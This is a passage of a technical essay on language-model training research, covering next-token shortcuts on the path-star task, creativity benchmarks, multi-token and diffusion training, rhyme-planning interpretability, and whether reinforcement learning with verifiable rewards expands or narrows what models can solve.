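Teacher-forcing lets the model take a shortcut. When it predicts the number after 12, it can already see the 12, so it only has to find the link that starts there and copy the number at the other end. It can do the same for every later number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, it predicts the later numbers almost perfectly, so training on them no longer pushes it towards working backwards.

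That leaves the first step, which is very hard to learn on its own. To get it right, the model must work backward through several steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong, so partial progress doesn't reduce the loss. If each of five steps had ten possible operations, only one combination in 100,000 would work.

Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 examples to train several networks, including GPT-2 and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The networks learned to reproduce the training answers but chose the first step at random on new graphs of the same shape. With five paths, they chose correctly about a fifth of the time. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that they failed even with two paths of length five. When given a wrong first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, which confirms that they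 had learned the shortcut.

Asking for the answer in reverse order made the puzzle easy, even for networks trained from scratch. Teacherless training, which hides the correct earlier tokens and makes the model predict the whole answer from the prompt, also worked on some of the easier graphs. On most graphs, though, the models couldn't learn even the training examples this way. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports that a model trained to fill in missing tokens in any order solved the puzzle reliably. So the networks could solve the puzzle, but ordinary next-token training had failed to teach them how.

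Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same problem affects stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. A model can learn to predict the resolution from what comes before it without learning that the author planned the backstory to make it possible. It might then invent conflicts and backstories at random and force an ending onto them. They acknowledge that this is hard to test.

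A later paper by Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), narrows the claim considerably. They had the model memorise one large graph instead of reading a new graph in each prompt. They trained it on every link, in both directions, and on the first steps of 75% of the paths. It then predicted the first step of paths it had never seen, with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 points.

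The network had given points on the same path similar internal representations, even when those points never appeared together in training. It could therefore find the first step without tracing the path, by picking the centre's neighbour whose representation was most similar to the goal's. Nobody fully understands why this happens. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that it could help models find new connections between scattered facts, though their evidence comes only from artificial tasks. If they are right, next-token training hinders invention that draws on a model's own knowledge less than it hinders planning that depends on details in the prompt.

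### Four tasks with many right answers

The path-star puzzle has a single right answer, so it can't measure originality. Nagarajan and colleagues measured it instead with four tasks that have many acceptable answers. Sibling Discovery and Triangle Discovery are simple versions of Boden's combinational creativity, and the other two are simple versions of exploratory creativity.

| Task | What the model must write | Usual size |
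|---|---|---|
| Sibling Discovery | Two children of the same parent, then the parent | 5 parents with 500 children each |
| Triangle Discovery | Three points that are all linked to one another | 999 points |
| Circle Construction | A scrambled list of links that form a closed loop | Loops of 9 points |
| Line Construction | A scrambled list of links that form a single line | Lines of 9 points |

Sibling Discovery imitates riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Shoes and spies are the children, and sneakers are the parent that connects them. Triangle Discovery resembles looking for a feedback loop among known causes and effects. In both tasks, the model has to remember the graph from training. Circle and Line Construction are more like designing a solvable puzzle. Two lists that differ only in the names of the points count as the same, just as changing the characters'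 names doesn't make a new plot.

The creativity score is the share of samples that follow the rules, differ from the training examples and don't repeat one another:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of distinct samples that are coherent and original}}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

In one illustration, a model writes eight strings. Three break the rules, two copy the training data and one repeats another sample, so the score is 2/8.

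The argument against next-token training is easiest to follow in Sibling Discovery. Suppose there are 100 parents with 50 children each. A planner would pick a parent and then two of its children, so it would need to know only each child's parent, or $100 \times 50 = 5{,}000$ facts.

A next-token learner sees both children before it predicts their parent, so it can look the parent up. Once it learns this shortcut, training no longer encourages it to choose the parent in advance. It then has to learn the second child directly from the first, and each of the 5,000 children can be followed by about 50 others. That makes roughly $100 \times 50^2 = 250{,}000$ pairs to learn, 50 times the number of parent-child links.

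The larger experiment had 2,500 parent–child links and about 1.25 million sibling pairs. Its 50,000 training examples were more than enough to learn the links but covered at most 4% of the pairs. Unlike the path-star failure, this is a problem of inefficiency, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data.

### Higher scores and less copying

The larger experiments used Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Nagarajan and colleagues trained it further on each task, using either next-token training alone or a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. Models trained with the mixture scored higher on all four tasks, and nearly five times as high on the two discovery tasks, even though the researchers had chosen a learning rate that favoured next-token training.

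The researchers also tested a text diffusion model with 90 million parameters. Such a model starts with masked tokens and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. The diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a GPT-2 model of similar size trained on next-token prediction. Teacherless training gave the small GPT-2 model little or no benefit, probably because the objective is hard for small networks to learn.

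The next-token models scored badly mainly because they copied strings from the training data, not because they wrote nonsense. The multi-token models usually copied much less, although the small ones copied slightly more on the construction tasks. The multi-token model had still memorised its training data. The experimenters had put a random string in front of each training example, and when they supplied those strings again, the model reproduced the examples perfectly. It wrote new answers only when it received new random strings.

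If next-token training struggles because the parent comes last in the sequence, putting it first should help. It did, but the model still scored well below the multi-token model trained on the original order. The lost plan is therefore probably only part of the explanation. In the other three tasks, no order is easier than any other, so rearranging the tokens can't help.

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. At equal quality, the larger multi-token models wrote slightly more varied summaries than next-token models on one of two datasets. The difference wasn't always visible on the other, and it didn't appear in smaller models.

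Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are tiny and test only novelty within the training distribution. None of the tasks involves transformative creativity or judging whether an idea is worth having. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and written reasoning, so a model that can write out a plan before answering might do better. The researchers doubt that trying out ideas in text is an efficient way to search a very large space, but they didn't test this.

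### Randomness before the first word

The random strings in these experiments came from a technique called seed-conditioning. During training, each example begins with a meaningless prefix, such as ten random capital letters. To get a new answer, the user supplies a new prefix. The models then produced varied and original strings even when they always output the most likely token. Without the prefixes, Gemma's score was close to zero even with temperature sampling, because it kept producing the same few strings.

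Temperature adds randomness one token at a time, so the network may have to keep track of many possible ideas at every step. A seed prefix might instead let it settle on one idea before it writes anything. In Sibling Discovery, for example, the seed could determine the parent. Nagarajan and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and they don't know why seeds with no connection to the examples work at all.

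The method also has practical drawbacks. It requires special training, didn't help the diffusion model, and on some tasks helped the small GPT-2 model only when sampling was limited to the 50 most likely tokens.

Random text can also make a model's output more varied without this training. In *Moir* (2026), over 52% of the texts that OLMo-2-7B-Instruct wrote without a prompt began with the same marker. Putting one random token in front cut the share of the most common opening to 0.66%. This result covers only how the texts begin, so it doesn't show that their ideas were more original.

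### How next-token models plan

Next-token training can teach a model to prepare for tokens beyond the next one. When a transformer predicts a token, it can use the internal activity it computed at earlier positions. Training can therefore change what the network computes at one position to improve its predictions at later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that networks prepare information in advance when an artificial task requires it. On ordinary text, GPT-2 did little of this, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters did more.

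This ability doesn't solve the path-star puzzle, according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). A model that has learned the shortcut can predict the later numbers without using anything it prepared earlier, so training gives it no signal to improve that preparation.

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyme. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

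Lindsey and colleagues looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

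The insertions are strong evidence of planning because they changed what the model wrote. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model wrote the others without a plan or their tools failed to detect one. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also received further training after next-token prediction, so the experiment can't show at which stage it learned to plan.

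Later work on open models suggests that this kind of planning depends on model size, though the studies disagree about smaller models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), strengthening the features for a different rhyme changed which rhyme Qwen3 models chose, but only in the larger models (8 to 14 billion parameters). *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found clear signs of a plan at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested.

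*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested 8,640 lines in smaller open models and found no plan for the rhyme at the line break. Activity at the line break strongly affected the next word, but the effect was gone six words later, and the models chose the rhyme only when they reached it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the subject of the original finding, is probably 100 to 1,000 times larger, so the paper describes that finding as "not recovered" rather than refuted.

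The rhyme experiments show that a model that writes one token at a time can plan. Next-token training may still teach planning inefficiently, which large models might overcome because they have far more data and capacity than Gemma had in the sibling task. Choosing a familiar rhyme one line ahead is also much easier than planning a plot.

### Multi-token training in larger models

Next-token prediction was still the dominant way to train large language models in 2026, according to *NITP* (2026), but many developers now add a multi-token objective. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use one. The main network still learns to predict the next token, while small additional modules learn to predict the tokens after it. With $K$ modules, the total loss is

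$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k,$$

where $L_k$ is the loss of module $k$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the modules count.

Early results were modest. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), models with 7 billion parameters did no better on multiple-choice tests when trained to predict two tokens at a time, and slightly worse with four. They improved a little on summarisation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found no gain in accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters. *KORMo* (2025), which compared next-token and multi-token prediction on 60 billion tokens of English text, found next-token prediction better overall for small models.

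Teoh compared models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, adding modules for three extra tokens. Teoh also tested a variant called Soft-MTP, which removes what the paper identifies as a noisy part of the usual training signal. The modules in this variant learn to match the main network's own next-token predictions, which the network makes later, when it has seen more of the text. The largest models scored as follows:

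| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
| Average accuracy on eight language tests | 56.8% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GSM8K school mathematics | 47.7% | 48.6% | 49.7% |
| MATH-500 competition mathematics | 24.8% | 23.2% | 25.0% |
| HumanEval programming, pass@64 | 39.0% | 40.9% | 43.9% |
| MBPP programming, pass@64 | 58.8% | 59.8% | 61.0% |

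Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so standard multi-token training made the models slightly worse at their main task. The programming results are the most encouraging sign that multi-token training may increase variety. Varied attempts help on pass@64 because only one of the 64 has to work. Soft-MTP's lead over standard multi-token training on these tests also grew with the number of attempts. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, and Soft-MTP's lead over next-token training there is eight problems.

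The clearest benefit is speed. The modules draft several tokens, then the main network checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. This made Teoh's multi-token models 1.7 to 2 times as fast.

The fivefold gain in originality has not carried over to larger models so far. The original result could still be right, because these studies mostly measure accuracy and use a different training method. Teoh's modules predict three extra tokens, while teacherless training hides the entire answer. Ordinary models may also have less to gain than the artificial tasks suggested, since *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) found that they already contain much information about later tokens. Other researchers have tried training models to predict further ahead. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes one such objective, in which the model predicts a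 compressed summary of the upcoming text.

### Text diffusion models at larger scale

Text diffusion models depart further from next-token prediction, but they need more computation to train. Earlier research estimated that they need about 16 times as much as a next-token model that predicts text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) checked this estimate in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* by training about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters. When they scored a diffusion model in the order it actually fills in tokens, the estimate fell to 12.8 times.

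More recent designs reduce it further by dividing the text into blocks. The model writes the blocks from left to right but can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. With a more efficient architecture, the multiple was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of 8 and 3.0 for blocks of 4. Developers accept this disadvantage mainly because diffusion models can write several tokens at once. Wang and colleagues cite open models that generate text about 2.5 times as fast as comparable next-token models, and commercial systems whose makers claim they are up to 10 times as fast.

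The diffusion models that take the least compute to train are therefore the ones that most resemble next-token models. The small diffusion model that did so well in Sibling Discovery worked on the whole string at once, the design that takes the most compute. Wang and colleagues measured how well their models predict existing text and answer standard test questions, so their results don't show whether a large diffusion model would also be more original.

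## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or concentrate existing ones?

Most of the experiments on planning left out reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model can try ideas and find out which work. In Go, this kind of practice produced moves that no teacher had shown the program. A language model, however, starts from human text, and during reinforcement learning it learns only from answers it happens to write. Reinforcement learning might therefore do little more than make the model give its best existing answers more often.

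### Eight wrong answers

GRPO, a widely used method for RLVR, compares the rewards, each 1 or 0, within a group of answers to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an answer more likely if its relative score $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

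Suppose one of eight answers is correct. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct answer gets a relative score of 2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0. The program adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so all eight relative scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that these are the problems for which the model most needs new ways of reasoning.

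Reinforcement learning also affects problems that the model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time, as Zhou (2026) calculates in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. Zhou argues that training on other problems, which adjusts the same parameters, can make a rare correct answer vanish before any group includes it. An all-wrong group doesn't itself make the correct answer less likely.

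### One attempt or 256

To find out whether training has added or removed solvable problems, researchers measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k,$$

and the score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

If a base model solves each of two test problems 1% of the time, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%. If training then raises the success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem. The base model scores higher when both models get at least 69 attempts per problem.

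Pass@k at large $k$, which many researchers treat as the limit of what a model can do, is informative only when $k$ is a number of attempts that someone could actually make. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) notes that as $k$ grows without limit, the measure counts every problem the model has any chance of solving. Even a hopeless model would then solve everything, since no text has a probability of exactly zero.

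### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that RLVR only concentrates existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that another team had trained by GRPO. They used six benchmarks, from the school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard American competition for school students. The largest $k$ was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME. They also tested two coding models and one model that solves mathematical problems that include pictures.

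The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Two models with especially strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started almost 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind too. The coding and picture problems showed the same pattern.

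Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from a competition-level collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it at several stages:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
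| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With more reinforcement learning, the model became more reliable but could solve fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's reversed only part of this decline.

They also asked whether the trained model's reasoning paths, the written steps that lead to its answers, were new. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. For two AIME problems, the researchers measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found that the solutions were of a kind the base model already tended to write. They concluded that RLVR introduces no fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's.

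Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, had a different effect. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues suggest that the space of possible texts is too large for reinforcement learning to explore by chance. Starting from the base model's tendencies lets it find rewards at all, but also keeps the search close to what the model already does.

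The evidence that reinforcement learning reduces the number of problems a model can solve is broad, but less uniform than the summary suggests. After 150 training steps, Qwen2.5-7B still scored slightly higher than its base model at pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark (97.2% versus 96.2%). Models trained with three of the six reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues compared also matched or marginally outperformed the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems. The evidence about reasoning paths is more limited because the probability measurements cover only two problems.

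### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model may do well at large $k$ partly by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. They compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model and had another language model check each solution several times. The base model caught up when only the final answer had to be correct, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the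 base model's training data ended.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. If sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, sound solutions tend to receive above-average rewards. Training therefore makes them more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But late in their own training run, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, many of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

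Guessing can't account for all of Yue and colleagues' results. They checked some solutions by hand, and 24 of the 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning. The curves also crossed for code, where a program can't easily pass a full set of tests by luck. The stricter measure made less difference on the other benchmarks that Wen and colleagues tried, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Their result weakens Yue and colleagues' case on hard competition problems with short numerical answers, where luck matters most.

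### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues also argued in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, that the experiments stopped too early and covered too little. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier studies had trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and had ended before real exploration could begin. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more subjects. They reported new patterns of reasoning and concluded that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve, though they acknowledged some losses on pass@k.

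The choice of tasks may matter as much as the length of training. Base models have already been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so they can solve many standard problems if they try often enough. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports controlled experiments in which pass@128 improved only when earlier training had covered a task only lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain why studies of artificial puzzles often report new abilities while studies of standard mathematics don't.

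### When a crossing is real

Both sides had assumed the crossings were real. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) asked how many could be due to chance. The scores for 100 and 101 attempts come from the same answers to the same problems, so bad luck on a few problems can lower the whole right-hand end of a curve. Separate error bars at each $k$ don't account for this. Yang instead calculated an error band for the difference between the two models' scores across the full range of $k$. A crossing counts only if the band lies wholly above zero at some small $k$ and wholly below zero at some larger one.

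Yang applied this test to nine public models, using 1,000 problems and limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models. All four fell behind their base models between 25 and 74 attempts, but only the one based on Qwen2.5-7B passed the test. It passed narrowly, and no longer passed after a correction for the number of models tested. The other crossings may still be real, because 1,000 problems are often too few to detect a small loss. In simulations based on the ProRL results, a test of that size detected the loss only 21% of the time.

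The length limit mattered a great deal because base models tend to ramble, and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B ran out in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR itself, and the base model did not overtake it. With 32,000 tokens, the base model ran out in only 6% of its answers and overtook DeepScaleR by a statistically significant margin, so the shorter limit had hidden a real loss from training.

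Yang then ran a cleaner comparison with the 32,000-token limit, 128 answers per problem, and 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training data:

| Trained model | Lead over base model at pass@1 | Lead at pass@128 | Significant crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, between 12 and 63 attempts |
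| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

Long training therefore didn't prevent the loss with ProRL, at least in mathematics. ProRL's claims about less familiar subjects could still be right, since Yang's comparison didn't include those subjects. The loss isn't inevitable, because the two larger models avoided it. But they were also trained differently from the smaller ones, so size may not be the reason.

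### A few problems lost completely

The losses were concentrated in very few problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems that their base model had solved at least once. Judging by the figures, each also solved about a dozen problems that the base model had never solved. Those may not all reflect new abilities, because a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will usually fail all 128.

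Training can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that looked equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Of the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, the trained model no longer solved 44%, and its success rate on the rest typically rose sevenfold.

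On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their answers properly but repeatedly reached the same wrong result. Yang gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution to nine of these problems. Even with the first 4,096 tokens, ProRL reached the right answer only 17% of the time. In one case, a trained model identified that two regions overlapped, which was the key to the problem, but then rejected this and gave the answer that ignores the overlap.

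Zhou suggests preventing such losses by using ordinary GRPO only on problems that the original base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the other problems, training only penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, this method improved both pass@1 and pass@256 compared with ordinary GRPO. Zhou doesn't claim that it finds solutions the base model lacked. Yang's results also suggest that the base model's success rate is a crude guide to which problems need protection, since problems with the same rate can fare so differently.

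To see whether the trained models catch up with still more attempts, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested the results on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hardest. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096, though by then the gaps were within the margin of error. A version trained to imitate 1,405 reference solutions never fell behind and finished 24 problems ahead. As with distillation in the earlier study, the model could solve more problems after training on outside solutions, but not after practicing on its own answers. However, these training runs had 17 to 30 times fewer steps than DeepScaleR or ProRL.

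### Four tokens in a hundred

If reinforcement learning only concentrated probability on answers that the base model already favoured, sampling the base model more sharply could bring the same benefit. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On 500 fairly easy problems, an elaborate sharpening method raised accuracy from 71% to 73%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84%. On AIME problems, sharpening brought no consistent gain.

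A different experiment worked much better. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, the program inserted the trained model's choice. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90% of the improvement on 120 AIME problems. Only making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Simple rules for inserting "Wait", a word the trained model often used before checking its work, made the results worse. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, along with many less visible choices of wording.

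The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning created new reasoning paths, but their result suggests that the useful decisions can be separated from the loss of variety. A trained model's own pass@256 may therefore understate the value of what it learned.

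### Help with problems the model never solves

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing signal on the hardest problems. Their method, which they call curriculum reinforcement learning, repeats three steps:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, which sorts the problems by difficulty and identifies those it never solves.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that lie near or just beyond the limit, and the model learns to imitate them.
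3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on a range of problems that is hard but still includes enough that the model can sometimes solve.

A few solutions can make a difference because a small rise in the success rate makes a group much more likely to contain a correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight contain one, compared with about 15 in a hundred at 2%.

They ran three rounds on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested them on MATH500 and two years of AIME. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The base models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After curriculum training, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

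This is evidence that training can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the base model and ordinary RLVR, so the results don't show how much the written solutions would have achieved alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to check AIME solutions, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to finish an answer or present it properly. The curriculum also didn't always beat ordinary RLVR. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12% to 37%, while the curriculum raised it to 33%.

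### What is left of the limit

Yue and colleagues' main observation still holds for one kind of training. When a model trains only on its own answers to familiar kinds of mathematics and coding problems, and is rewarded only for the final result, it mostly becomes more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. It may also lose the ability to solve a small number of problems. The best evidence for this loss comes from models with 1.5 billion parameters, where it affects two or three problems in a hundred.

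Their broader conclusion, that the base model sets a limit on what RLVR can achieve, is much less certain. It doesn't apply when a teacher supplies solutions, and it may not apply to tasks that the earlier training barely covered. Yue and colleagues applied it only to current methods and thought that better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment, might overcome the limit. The models trained in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the far larger training runs behind the leading models of 2026.

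The distinction between adding abilities and concentrating existing ones is also less clear when a solution has many steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will write the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, it will write the whole proof about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but nobody would ever have seen it produce the proof.

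## When does reward teach a model to combine skills in new ways?

A model may be able to carry out every step of a proof without ever having combined them. Ordinary mathematics is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, because nobody knows exactly what a large model's training text contained. A model that solves a new problem after reinforcement learning may have combined two skills for the first time, or it may have got better at recalling a combination it had already read. Researchers therefore invent skills that can't have appeared in the training text, teach them to a model one at a time, and test whether it learns to combine them. They call these atomic skills, meaning single operations that the model can already perform and that can be parts of larger solutions.

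### Learning f(g(x)) from f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "hess" into "hes". Another adds the string's mirror image, turning "hes" into "hesseh". Applying these functions to "hess" in the opposite order gives "heseh", so a model has to get both the functions and their order right.

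The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions. The model solved problems with the definitions in view. They then deleted the definitions and trained the model on its own correct answers, so it had to memorise what each name meant. The definitions stayed hidden from then on.

In a second stage, two copies of the model trained by reinforcement learning, one on single functions and the other on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). The reward depended only on the final string. A third copy trained on pairs by rejection fine-tuning, a supervised method in which the model writes answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model learns to predict their tokens. The test problems used functions that did not appear in the second stage.

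| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs raised accuracy even on four-function problems, from about 1% to 15%. On three-function problems, the other models' errors mostly came from ignoring part of the problem or misreading the order of the functions. The model trained on pairs with reinforcement learning never ignored part of the problem, and its most common error was getting a single function wrong.

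On hard problems with five functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, its lead shrank with more attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues suspect that those experiments also used problems the base models could already solve.

Some of the skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. For example, given 95, 14 and 18, the player can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown and the single string functions solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning that included pairs of string functions raised this to 35%, although it involved no Countdown puzzles. The same training did not help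 on Countdown if the model had not learned the basics of the puzzle first.

These results are good evidence that reward can teach a model to carry out combinations it could rarely manage before. They are weaker evidence of creativity, because each string problem states which functions to combine and in what order. Similarly, an artist asked to draw a woman with a fish's tail, as in Boden's example of the mermaid, needs skill but doesn't have to come up with the idea.

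### Both skills have to come first

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, asked what a model must know before reward can teach it to combine skills. They invented thousands of biographies and taught small models two skills: answering questions from memory and answering them from facts in the prompt. A combined question needs both. For example, if asked what the business partner of a magazine's new editor does for a living, the model might have to find the editor in the prompt and remember who the partner is.

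The researchers tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on three kinds of combined question. Some followed a familiar chain of relations, some put familiar relations in a new order, and some involved a relation that did not appear in any training question.

| Training | Familiar chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills only | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Supervised, combined questions only | 90% | 76% | 18% |
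| Supervised, separate skills and combined questions | 80% | 63% | 43% |
| Supervised on separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |

Supervised training on combined questions alone worked very well until a new relation appeared, which suggests that the model had memorised chains. Reinforcement learning did best on new relations and needed only 12,800 combined questions, compared with about 181,000 for supervised training. But a model that had learned only one of the two skills didn't generalise well after the same reinforcement learning. Using it to practise only the separate skills didn't help much either, leaving accuracy at about 28% on all three kinds of question.

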